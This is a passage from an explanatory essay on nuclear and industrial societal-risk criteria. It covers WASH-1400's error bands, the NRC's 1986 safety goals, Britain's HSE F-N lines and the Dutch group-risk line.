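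The single numbers in the study have the same problem. The summary gives a person living near a reactor a 1-in-5-billion chance of dying in a nuclear accident each year, which comes from spreading an average of 0.003 early deaths a year over 15 million neighbours. Another table, which is supposed to include cancers, gives 0.07 deaths a year for the whole country, but this can't be the full toll. The area under an F-N curve is the average number of deaths a year, and a curve that passes through 5,100 deaths at a frequency of 0.0001 a year has an area of at least 0.51. The 0.07 seems to count only one year of cancers from each accident. Multiplying it by 30 gives about two deaths a year, some 700 times the average for early deaths.

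Early deaths and later cancer deaths differ enough to justify drawing a separate curve for each. Dying of cancer in 30 years is different from dying in a fire today, and even the largest accident would raise the cancer rate in the exposed population by only about 9%, which the team thought was too little to detect statistically. But the summary drew a curve only for the early deaths, which were fewer, and gave the cancer deaths as a yearly rate next to the much higher normal rate.

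### The critics and the error bands

The American Physical Society also published a study of reactor safety in 1975. According to Physics Today, the study group did not review Rasmussen's work on WASH-1400, but it called for a much larger research programme to reduce the remaining uncertainties.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, published an independent evaluation of WASH-1400, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*, in 1977. It disputed the government's use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. The group also objected to how Rasmussen's team had handled quality assurance, the checks that a plant's parts are made and installed as designed. These checks matter because a failure rate based on sound parts is too low for defective ones.

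In the same year, after Congressman Morris Udall complained about the executive summary, the NRC appointed a committee under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. Its members held a wide range of views on nuclear safety. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bands were too narrow (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

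The uncertainty bands look odd because Rasmussen's team claimed to know the frequency of accidents that had never happened at least as well as the frequency of disasters that had happened once. The summary gives the probability of a nuclear accident to within a factor of 5 in either direction. For the largest recorded disasters of other kinds, the range runs from a twentieth of the estimate to five times it.

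Lewis and his colleagues blamed thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million demands. If 1% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about 11 times as often.

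Other errors overstated the risk. The team often chose cautious values where the data were uncertain and gave operators little credit for improvising, as operators had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. But the committee was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to the risk as the study claimed. In a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he had no reason to think the study overstated or understated the risk itself, but he believed Rasmussen agreed that it greatly understated the uncertainty.

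In its reply, the industry conceded much of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews by the electricity companies' research institute, concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and could not be more than 4 times too low. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the study's predictions with operating experience, reports the institute's view that the bounds were "not necessarily" greatly understated, which is hard to reconcile with a factor of 13.

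Despite all this, the Lewis committee called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. Its strongest criticism was of the presentation. Reviewers could hardly follow a calculation through the report, and the executive summary, the only part most people read, didn't properly describe the full consequences or the uncertainty. One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned more fundamentally whether the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show. This is the gap of 300 worked out above, which narrower calculated error bands would not close.

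### The 1979 statement and Three Mile Island

In 1975 the NRC's press release repeated the claim that nuclear plants were 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

The NRC did not reject the whole study. It supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment and let its staff use the results to compare designs or rank accidents, since an error that affects every estimate equally does not change those comparisons. Staff who used the curves to compare nuclear power with other hazards had to show the wide range of uncertainty. The NRC also stopped distributing the study without a copy of the Lewis report.

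Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had included a relief valve that fails to close in their event trees. They had also found that small leaks, human error and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators focused on. The Lewis committee had complained months earlier that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this finding.

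The accident restored the study's reputation as a guide to what could go wrong, but it gave weaker support to the study's numbers. American plants had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of any core melt in that time was about 2%, and even at the top of the study's error band it was only about 10%. One accident isn't enough to establish a frequency, but this one fits the view that the error bands were too narrow. However, nobody died of radiation soon after the accident, which agrees with the study's prediction for a typical core melt.

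The NRC now describes WASH-1400 as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. In 1979, the agency accepted that its review of the study had been inadequate. When it later replaced the study's estimates with those of a new one, NUREG-1150, it set up a committee of American and foreign experts in 1989 to review the new work.

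## Why did the US regulator decide against a societal risk goal in 1986?

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the NRC came under pressure to say how safe a reactor should be. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews the agency's safety work, asked for numerical goals that May. The president's commission on the accident and the agency's own inquiry also called for a clearer statement of its safety philosophy. In response, the NRC issued its Safety Goal Policy Statement in August 1986. It includes a goal for society as a whole, but it doesn't limit how many people one accident may kill or how many a plant may kill on average.

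### Ninety proposals

The commissioners had many numbers to choose from. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, compared about 90 criteria for RAND, an American research organisation. They judged each one on seven points, including clarity, practicality and ability to cope with uncertain data. Some criteria differed by orders of magnitude although the arguments for them were equally plausible, and none dealt adequately with uncertainty. Solomon and Nelson combined the best ones into a hybrid, which included a limit on the average radiation dose to the whole population, but they called the basis for its numbers "simple and highly subjective".

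Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, proposed limit lines on a frequency-consequence graph. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, one version of their societal line allowed 100 later cancer deaths and the other allowed 0.1. They did not choose between the two, which differed by a factor of 1,000. They had a firmer basis for the property damage line. They took the most that insurers would cover at the time, $300 million for an accident with a frequency of about 1 in 100,000, and drew a line with a slope of -1 through that point.

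Even the industry's trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, proposed a societal limit of less than 0.1 deaths a year on average for every 1,000 megawatts of capacity, about the capacity of one large reactor.

The safeguards committee set out its own scheme in October 1980, in the report NUREG-0739. According to NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, it was the only proposal formally presented to the Commission. The committee wanted an upper limit and a stricter goal for each of fuel melting, individual risk and societal risk.

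The committee based its limits on societal risk on deaths from coal power. By one estimate, pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, which a large reactor generates in a little over a year. The committee took the low end, 10 deaths, as the upper limit for delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant, and set the goal at 2. For early deaths, it set both figures at one-fifth of those levels.

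It also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. Ten deaths then count as 16 "equivalent" deaths, 100 count as 251, and 1,000 count as about 4,000. The two imaginary plants each cause an average of 0.04 deaths a year, one through accidents with up to 1,000 deaths and the other through accidents with single deaths only. With this weighting, the first scores 0.091 and the second still scores 0.04, so a single number can distinguish them. The committee was willing to spend up to $5 million per equivalent early death avoided, so it would spend up to about $20 billion to prevent an accident with 1,000 deaths, compared with $5 billion without the weighting.

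Solomon and Nelson rejected any extra weighting for large accidents as double counting. They argued that a large accident is worse than many small ones because of its indirect effects, such as evacuation, clean-up and lost jobs. An analyst who counts those effects properly therefore has no reason, in their view, to add a further penalty. This argument holds only if analysts do count those effects. NUREG-0739 discussed the loss of an aquifer or rich farmland as a possible measure of harm, but the committee had no sound basis for a limit and didn't propose one.

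### The 1986 policy and its numbers

The NRC held two workshops in 1981, published a draft policy in February 1982 and revised it in 1983 for a two-year trial. The commissioners approved the final version in June 1986, two months after the Chernobyl accident.

The policy sets two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. Their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other societal risks.

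The policy also has two numerical limits, the quantitative health objectives:

- For an average person within 1 mile of the plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Analysts now use an early-death limit of 5 in 10 million per year and a cancer limit of 2 in a million per year. These limits imply that an American's ordinary yearly risk is about 1 in 2,000 for a fatal accident and 1 in 500 for a fatal cancer.

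The Commission chose 1 mile because people that close would generally face the greatest risk of early death. If nobody lives there, the analyst must assume someone lives 1 mile from the site boundary, so a plant cannot meet the limit just by having no close neighbours. For cancer, the Commission chose 10 miles because it expected most of the significant radiation exposure within that distance.

### Two sites with the same score

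The cancer objective sounds like a limit for society, because it refers to a population. But the number of people cancels out. If N people live within 10 miles, other causes give about 0.002 × N of them a fatal cancer each year. The plant may cause 0.1% of that number, so its expected cancer deaths per year, D, must satisfy

D ≤ 0.001 × 0.002 × N, or D/N ≤ 0.000002.

D/N is the average individual risk, so the objective allows more deaths where more people live. The table compares the same reactor at two imaginary sites, with one possible accident.

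| | Near a city | In a desert |
|---|---|---|
| People within 10 miles | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Accident frequency per year | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Each person's chance of fatal cancer after the accident | 2% | 2% |
| Average individual risk per year | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Cancer deaths from one accident | 20,000 | 20 |
| Expected cancer deaths per year | 2 | 0.002 |

Both sites meet the objective exactly, but on an F-N curve the same frequency would correspond to 20,000 deaths at one site and 20 at the other. Real plants should pose much less risk than this example. When the NRC compared a sample of plant risk assessments with the objectives, the results were well within both limits.

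In July 1985, a year before the Commission approved the policy, the safeguards committee wrote that the cancer limit was "not a societal risk goal but an individual risk goal", because it did not depend on how many people were affected. The wording still misled readers such as the Los Angeles Times, whose *The Nation* (1986) described the limit as one on the number of cancer deaths.

The 1982 and 1983 drafts used a distance of 50 miles instead of 10, which would have weakened the limit without making it societal. A circle with a 50-mile radius has 25 times the area of one with a 10-mile radius. If people lived evenly across the larger circle and nearly all the radiation stayed within 10 miles, the average risk over 50 miles would be about a twenty-fifth of the average over 10 miles, so a plant could be about 25 times as dangerous and still pass. The shorter distance protects nearby residents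 better but ignores cancers farther away.

Griesmeyer and Okrent describe how a similar focus on local risk went wrong with coal. Power companies could reduce illness near a plant more cheaply by building a taller chimney than by removing the sulphur from the smoke. Taller chimneys lowered the risk to each neighbour, but the smoke spread over more people and caused acid rain far away.

### The Commission's reasons

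The Commission didn't openly reject a societal limit. It said the 0.1% ratio reflected both of its qualitative goals, because at that level people living or working near a plant would have no special reason to worry. This is a good reason to limit individual risk, but it doesn't explain why 20,000 deaths in one accident would be an insignificant addition to society's risks. The policy also gives no figure for the comparison with coal or other sources that the societal goal calls for.

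Uncertainty in risk estimates was probably another reason. In the 1982 draft, the NRC proposed a separate limit on core melts because risk assessments were so uncertain, especially about harm outside the plant. In 1979, it had withdrawn its support for WASH-1400's comparison of reactors with other hazards. A societal limit would have required the NRC to rely on the same kind of estimate again, for large populations and long distances. The health objectives also require estimates of deaths, but only for people near the plant.

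An individual limit is also fair in one respect, since it gives a city resident and a farmer the same protection. The Commission had other ways to deal with large accidents, and its policy emphasised containment buildings, emergency planning and sites with fewer people nearby. It intended the goals to test whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough, not to decide whether to license a particular plant, so the siting rules would deal with a dangerous plant beside a city.

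Population size does enter the NRC's cost-benefit analysis. The 1983 version of the policy valued each person-rem of avoided dose (one rem of radiation to one person) at $1,000. An improvement that spares a million people one rem each would be worth $1 billion, but the same improvement at a desert site with a thousand people would be worth only $1 million. However, this analysis comes late in the process. Before the NRC can order an existing plant to make a safety improvement beyond adequate protection, it must find that the improvement would substantially increase safety. Its staff usually judge this by the reduction in core damage frequency and the chance that the containment fails, neither of which depends on how many people live nearby.

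The strongest objection to the policy is that these safeguards, even combined, don't set a limit on societal risk. A regulator can apply all of them and still not know how often the country should expect an accident with 10,000 deaths, or whether that frequency is acceptable. The safeguards committee's proposal would at least have required the regulator to estimate the average number of deaths, with large accidents counting for more, and decide whether it was acceptable.

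Three commissioners concurred in the final statement, but two of them, James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal, added their own views. The statement also dropped the numerical limit on core melts and the cost-benefit figure. The Commission instead promised to pursue reasonable assurance that no American plant would have a severe core damage accident, and asked its staff to study a guideline for large releases of radioactive material.

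### The large release that nobody could define

Under this guideline, the average frequency of a large release would have to be below one in a million per reactor-year. This would have fixed one point on a frequency-consequence graph with release size on the horizontal axis, but the policy didn't define the size of a large release.

In 1989 the staff suggested defining a large release as any release that could cause an early death outside the plant. The Commission asked for a definition based on the release itself, not on features of the site. By 1993 the staff had tested various releases at a representative site and concluded that any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

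Such a gap can arise if, for example, 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and a release expected once in a million years kills one of them. Each person's average risk is then one in a billion per year, or 1/500 of the early-death limit.

The safeguards committee supported the staff's request to stop, arguing that a definition would either replace the health objectives or, if consistent with them, be redundant. The Commission ended the work in June 1993. The committee was right if the health objectives already covered everything that mattered. But a limit on large accidents is supposed to be stricter than an average individual risk, so the gap the staff found was not in itself a reason to stop.

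### Two substitutes inside the plant

Even the health objectives were awkward for everyday decisions, because an analyst has to trace each accident from the reactor to its effects on people nearby. In 1990 the Commission endorsed a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a useful benchmark. In 1997 the staff added a guideline of 1 in 100,000 for large early release frequency. They derived it from existing risk assessments so that a plant meeting it would also meet the early-death objective. At that frequency, an average person within a mile can have up to a 5% chance of dying in each such release before the risk exceeds the individual limit of 1 in 2 million per year.

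The safeguards committee had backed this approach in 1996, saying it was impractical to rely only on the health objectives at individual plants. The two frequencies are easier to check because they concern equipment and operators more than weather and cancer rates. But they are even further from a societal limit, because they leave out the surrounding population.

### Attempts to change the policy

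By the late 1990s the policy no longer matched what the NRC's staff did. NRC (1998) listed several reasons to revise it, including the safeguards committee's proposal to make core damage frequency a fundamental safety goal. In 1997 the staff had also pointed out that no goal covered land contamination, although Chernobyl had shown that it could do major harm to society.

In 2000 the staff considered a numerical goal for land contamination and other effects on society. They decided against it because their tools were poor at estimating contaminated land and total radiation dose far from a plant. Instead, they recommended a general statement about avoiding harm to the environment. Travers (2001) sent the commissioners a revised policy in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*. The commissioners declined to issue it and told the staff to come back when other work on using risk in regulation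 was further along. According to the NRC history, the 1986 statement had never changed as of August 2025.

The Fukushima accident in 2011 reopened the question. SECY-12-0110, a staff paper from August 2012, set out three options for dealing with the economic damage from a release, including contaminated property. The commissioners could change nothing, update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis, or explore larger changes such as a new policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals. Most of the safeguards committee wanted to explore larger changes, but three members preferred the update, partly because it would keep the rules stable. The staff also recommended the update, and the Commission chose it in March 2013. The commissioners said economic consequences should not have the same standing in regulation as adequate protection of health and safety.

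A more recent dispute was over whether even the individual limits should be binding. Designers of advanced reactors who use the NRC's frequency-consequence target also compare their plant's total risk with the two health objectives, which were never a legal requirement. From 2020, NRC staff drafted new licensing rules for these reactors, known as Part 53, that would have made the objectives legally binding. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) recounts that the commissioners rejected this and told the staff to let each applicant propose and justify a measure of overall risk.

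White favours the change, and his organisation, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, had asked the NRC for more flexible rules. He argues that requiring applicants to meet the health objectives would in effect have forced all of them to carry out a detailed probabilistic risk assessment, even where a simpler analysis could show that the reactor was safe. One commissioner listed the health objectives, core damage frequency and the release frequencies as possible measures, along with new ones that applicants might develop. An applicant could propose a limit on total deaths, but has little reason to choose a stricter test than its competitors face.

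## How does Britain use F-N lines?

Britain has a limit, at least as guidance, on how many people one accident may kill, which the NRC chose not to set. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if a single accident killing 50 or more people is expected there more often than once in 5,000 years. The frequency comes from a study of one place in the Thames estuary.

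### Canvey Island

In the 1970s oil companies had permission to build more refineries around Canvey Island, which already had large hazardous installations. HSE had the whole area assessed by the Safety and Reliability Directorate, the nuclear body where Kinchin worked, and published reports in 1978 and 1981. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* traces the study to a proposal to withdraw permission for one of the new refineries.

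The first study led to safety improvements. HSE calculated that these cut the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that the remaining risk was just tolerable.

This decision is the main evidence behind the British criterion, and it is rather thin. Ministers were judging existing plants, beside people who already lived there, and closing the plants would have been expensive. Their decision is better evidence of what one government was willing to tolerate at one site than of what people would accept from a new plant.

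### Tolerable and acceptable risk

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in 1988. After a second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point, it published a revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992).

HSE distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk if they live with it for the sake of some benefit, but expect someone to keep it under review and reduce it where possible. This gives three regions:

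- In the top region the risk is intolerable, and no ordinary benefit can justify it.
- In the middle region the operator may run the plant, but must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator has to pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.
- In the bottom region the risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not usually ask for more.

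For individual risk, HSE put the top boundary at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The bottom boundary was 1 in a million. New nuclear stations also had a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for the public, which the inspector at Hinkley Point had proposed.

Societal risk was harder. HSE wanted to calculate a plant's "total detriment", its expected harm, including deaths, lost land and political disruption. It also wanted to keep the full table of outcomes beside the total, much as Kaplan and Garrick had recommended. But nobody could put a price on all these harms, so HSE picked one large accident as a reference point and compared it with other disasters that Britain had taken precautions against.

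Besides Canvey, HSE used the Thames Barrier as a comparison. The barrier's designers had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE concluded from these two cases that the highest chance of a major disaster society would tolerate was roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, and that society aimed for 1 in 5,000 if possible.

HSE took the nuclear equivalent of a Canvey accident to be one that would eventually kill 100 to 1,000 people, mostly through cancer. It estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would have about the same chance of causing several hundred deaths as the Canvey installations. If that chance was 1 in 5,000 a year, each reactor's chance was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 a year.

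In 1988 HSE had gone further and suggested a national limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years from all Britain's modern reactors combined. By 1992 it thought such a limit impractical, because companies would propose stations one at a time and nobody knew how safe future designs would be. It preferred a limit on major accidents at each plant, which is easier to apply but allows the national risk to grow with every new station.

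### How one point became a line

A single point does not define the tolerable frequency of accidents with 20 deaths, or 2,000. In 1991 a government advisory committee on dangerous substances needed limits for lorries, trains and ports, which can have accidents of almost any size. According to HSE, the committee used the second Canvey report to set the limit of tolerability at 500 deaths with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. It then drew a line through that point with a slope of -1, which made no extra allowance for aversion to large accidents.

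The limit is therefore 0.0002 × 500, or 0.1, divided by the number of deaths:

F(N) = 0.1/N.

The committee drew a second line, F(N) = 0.0001/N, with the same slope and frequencies 1,000 times lower, and called risks below it negligible. The two lines divided the F-N diagram into three bands, one for each region.

It also wanted to identify ports that were below the limit but unusually dangerous for the amount of trade they handled. To set a "scrutiny" line for each port, it divided the risk at Canvey by the tonnage of dangerous goods there and multiplied the result by the port's tonnage. A port with half of Canvey's tonnage would get a line at half the frequency, or 1 in 10,000 a year for 500 deaths. If the port's curve came close to that line, it merited a special study even though its risk was tolerable. For a port busier than Canvey, the scrutiny line would lie above the limit, so only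 the limit applied.

The same calculation for all of Britain's trade gave a national scrutiny line, but the committee could not decide whether a risk above it would be intolerable. A limit based on one community is hard to apply to a whole country.

In *The risks from the transport of dangerous goods in Great Britain*, Riley, Gadd and Rowlands (2000) repeated the study with traffic data from the mid-1990s. For liquefied petroleum gas carried by road, they estimated a national frequency of 0.00166 a year for accidents with 100 or more deaths, which is above the 0.001 allowed by the Canvey line. They still considered the risk tolerable, which is defensible because the national total covers thousands of miles of road and the Canvey line was meant for one community. Their estimate was also cautious, since they assumed that all the gas travelled in large tankers and did not count recent improvements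 in tanker design and driver training.

Their curves also show a change that you could not see from a total. By the 1990s trains no longer carried chlorine or ammonia, two toxic gases that rarely escape but can kill many people when they do. The rail curve fell sharply at its right-hand end, where the largest accidents are. More chlorine went by road instead, but less ammonia, so the road curve hardly changed.

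### Fifty deaths instead of 500

HSE extended its framework to industry in general in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). Its societal criterion is that an accident killing 50 or more people "should be regarded as intolerable" if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

The frequency is the same as in 1991, but the number of deaths is a tenth as large. On a line with a slope of -1, the new point equals 500 deaths once in 50,000 years, so the criterion is ten times stricter. HSE again cited Canvey and the transport committee's endorsement of the Canvey limit, although the committee had used 500 deaths. Canvey therefore supports the older limit better than the newer one. HSE did say that its criterion was particularly for hazards that society has some choice about accepting, such as a chemical works beside a housing estate, which is a reason to be stricter.

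The criterion covers a "single major industrial activity", which can be all the chemical plants that one company controls on a site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. This definition prevents a company from meeting the criterion by assessing each storage tank separately. HSE warned that the criterion might not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also called its criteria "merely guidelines" and did not want them used as rigid benchmarks.

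HSE gave only that one point and referred readers elsewhere for ways to extend it. With the slope used in 1991, the line through the point is F(N) = 0.01/N. This line is still far more lenient towards large accidents than the Dutch one.

The table compares these lines with the imaginary plant that has four types of accident, killing 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people.

| Deaths (N) | Plant's F(N) | 1991 limit, 0.1/N | 1991 negligible line, 0.0001/N | 2001 point extended, 0.01/N |
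|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01111 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.00111 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.00011 | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.00011 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 |

Under the 1991 lines, the plant's risk falls in the middle region. At the four accident sizes, its accident frequencies are a ninth or a tenth of the limit and at least 100 times the negligible line. The risk would be intolerable if every accident were ten times more frequent, and negligible if every accident were 200 times less frequent.

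In the middle region, even well below the limit, the law requires an owner to make any safety improvement whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a new water-spray system would prevent the accidents with 1,000 deaths. These cause 0.01 deaths a year on average, so the system would save 0.4 lives over 40 years. If society values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000. The owner could not refuse to pay £1 million for the system, because that is only slightly more than the benefit, but could refuse to pay £100 million, which would be grossly disproportionate.

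The 2001 criterion gives a less clear result. At 50 deaths, the only point that HSE specified, the plant passes, with a frequency of 0.00011 against a limit of 0.0002. On the extended line, it exceeds the limit by about 10% at 1, 10 and 100 deaths. Cutting every frequency by a tenth would bring the curve below the line, but no risk assessment is accurate enough to detect a change that small. This is a good reason to use the line to identify risks that need closer study rather than to decide whether a plant is acceptable.

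### Housing, supermarkets and the risk integral

HSE applies stricter criteria to new buildings near an existing hazard, because refusing permission for a housing estate costs much less than rebuilding a chemical works. It bases its advice on the chance that a hypothetical resident would receive a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas, enough to kill a vulnerable person and seriously harm most others. In general, HSE advises against significant housing developments where this chance is above 10 in a million a year and does not object where it is below 1 in a million.

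Individual risk is a poor measure for a supermarket. Each shopper is there for an hour or so a week and runs very little risk, but an accident on a busy afternoon could kill hundreds. HSE therefore treated a shop with 100 customers at peak times like a group of 10 houses, and one with 300 customers like 30 houses.

This takes account of the people in the new building but not those already living nearby. By 1992 HSE had assessed more than 5,000 proposals in 15 years. It acknowledged that each added little to the national risk but together they could add a lot.

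An analyst could draw an F-N curve before and after each development, but the two curves may be hard to compare, and a planner with several possible sites needs to rank them. HSE has therefore also used a single number, the risk integral. For each accident, the analyst raises the number of deaths to a power of about 1.4, multiplies by the frequency, and adds up the results:

RI = Σ f × N^1.4.

Like the American safeguards committee's formula, which uses a power of 1.2, the risk integral gives extra weight to large accidents, which suits decisions about putting more people near a hazard. The imaginary plant with four accident types has a risk integral of 0.257, compared with 0.091 under the American formula.

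The training slides *individual vs societal risk* give figures for a chemical works at Sandbach in north-west England. Its expected casualties are about 0.02 a year, and its risk integral, in the same units, is 9.3 times as large. The worst accident on its F-N curve would cause 4,228 casualties and is expected about once in 39 million years.

*Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), an account of HSE's later work, lists several weaknesses of risk integrals. The exponent of 1.4 gives extra weight to the largest accidents, whose frequencies are the least certain. It also lets developers lower the calculated risk by "salami slicing", or splitting one proposal into several. Suppose an accident would kill everyone in a new block of flats for 1,000 people. The block counts as 1,000^1.4, or about 15,800. If the developer applies separately for ten blocks of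 100 people, and the planner assesses each as if the others did not exist, each counts as about 631 and the total is about 6,310. Without the exponent, the total would be 1,000 in both cases.

### The review after Buncefield

From 1999, regulations required the operators of Britain's most hazardous sites to tell HSE how likely major accidents were and how many people they might harm. HSE used this information to estimate the societal risk around all major hazard sites. According to O'Donnell, about 50 of roughly 1,400 sites exceeded the criterion of 50 people harmed once in 5,000 years.

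In December 2005 a large explosion destroyed much of the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. It happened early on a Sunday morning and nobody died, but many people worked in the offices next to the depot during the week. The government held a public consultation on societal risk in 2007, and the board investigating Buncefield supported HSE's work on the subject.

HSE then tested societal risk calculations around seven sites, with the help of three local planning authorities. It drew F-N curves against a set of sample lines with four bands, from "broadly acceptable" to "serious concern or intolerable". HSE would advise firmly against more building if a curve was well above the top line. It also tried maps that divided the land into one-hectare squares and marked in red any square with more than 0.01 expected deaths a year. A planner can use such a map to choose between two fields, but can't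 do so with an F-N curve for the whole site.

The project also examined whether the public is more averse to one large accident than to many small ones. A literature review found little evidence that people react to the number of deaths alone. They react more strongly to accidents that they dread, that suggest more danger to come, or that they can blame on a company or the government. O'Donnell reports that the balance of opinion was against giving large accidents extra weight in the calculation, though decision-makers might consider it afterwards. This supports a slope of -1 rather than the power of 1.4.

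HSE planned to introduce the new approach in 2010 or 2011 if other government departments agreed. Those departments had reason to hesitate, because stricter advice would have limited house building around many sites. The project does not seem to have led to a binding limit. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major hazard sites, HSE says its policy is not to enforce risk reduction for purely societal risks. It asks operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily and expects larger ones when old plant needs replacing. HSE would therefore not force a site's owner to act if the site exceeded the 50-death criterion but the risk to each individual was low enough.

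Companies still use the criterion. Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, write that industry widely relies on the 2001 document to set the boundaries between the three regions. They add that the document defines the boundaries clearly for individual risk but gives only guidance for societal risk.

### Nuclear targets and the 2026 revision

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, has its own targets for accidents. They resemble Farmer's line but use the dose to a person outside the site instead of the iodine released. Like the Canadian working group of 1978, ONR divides the doses into bands and sets a lower frequency for each higher band, so the targets form steps that descend from left to right.

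The staircase, like the American health objectives, doesn't account for how many people live nearby. ONR therefore has a separate target for accidents that cause 100 or more deaths, including later deaths from cancer. This target is a single point on an F-N diagram, and 100 deaths is the lower end of the range that HSE chose in 1992 for the nuclear equivalent of Canvey.

These targets are part of ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge an operator's safety case. In July 2026 ONR published a draft revision, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The consultation runs until 18 September, and ONR expects to publish the final version by the end of the year.

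In the consultation document, ONR (2026) proposes to rename its numerical targets "risk indicators". The lower level of each target, formerly the Basic Safety Objective, would become a "Regulatory Focus Level". Inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets this level. ONR also wants to relax some levels. For a person outside the site, the level for normal operation would rise from a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year to 0.1. One of the levels for faults would rise from 0.01 to 0.1 millisieverts. These doses are very small, and the changes do not affect the statutory dose limits.

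As of 2026, employers have a legal duty under a 1974 Act to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and a nuclear operator's licence requires an adequate safety case. HSE's 50-death criterion and most of ONR's principles are guidance rather than law. By June 2025 HSE had moved the 2001 document to the National Archives website. HSE (2025) said it was turning the tolerability framework into web pages and did not intend to change its principles, but was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on what is reasonably practicable. The nuclear limits are less settled because a government panel of experts is examining what level of nuclear risk is tolerable, and ONR intends to update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings.

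## Why was the Dutch line steeper, and what became of it?

For an accident with 100 deaths, the Dutch criterion for hazardous sites was about 1,000 times stricter than the British one. It covered accidents that kill 10 or more people outside the site, and put the highest frequency per year at

F(N) = 0.001/N².

This line has a slope of -2, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be 100 times rarer. The table compares it with a line of slope -1 drawn through Britain's 50-death criterion.

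| Deaths (N) | Dutch line, 0.001/N² | British point extended, 0.01/N | British ÷ Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000 years | 100 |
| 100 | Once in 10 million years | Once in 10,000 years | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | Once in a billion years | Once in 100,000 years | 10,000 |

The imaginary plant with four accident types is only just over the British line, but it exceeds the Dutch line by a factor of 111 at 10 deaths, 1,100 at 100 deaths and 10,000 at 1,000 deaths.

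### From filling stations to chemical plants

The Dutch call societal risk "group risk". DEGAS, a group that advised the Dutch government on aviation safety, recounts the history of group risk policy in *Veiligheid als deel van het geheel* (2011). Provincial officials in Groningen suggested such a policy in 1977. In 1983 the new environment ministry published a study of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) that covered every stage of handling down to the filling station. A national proposal followed in 1985 and an official policy in 1988–89.

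In 1984 gas explosions in Mexico City killed about 500 people, and a toxic release at Bhopal in India killed thousands. These accidents kept the ministry from closing its department for such risks. It had already drafted a letter closing the department but never sent it.

A committee on LPG warned in 1983 that a risk people accepted from LPG was not automatically acceptable from other industries. The 1988–89 policy nevertheless called for the same limit for the same effect, whatever the source. *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, by Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, explains that the government first developed the line for LPG filling stations and later applied it to every site under the European directive on major accidents.

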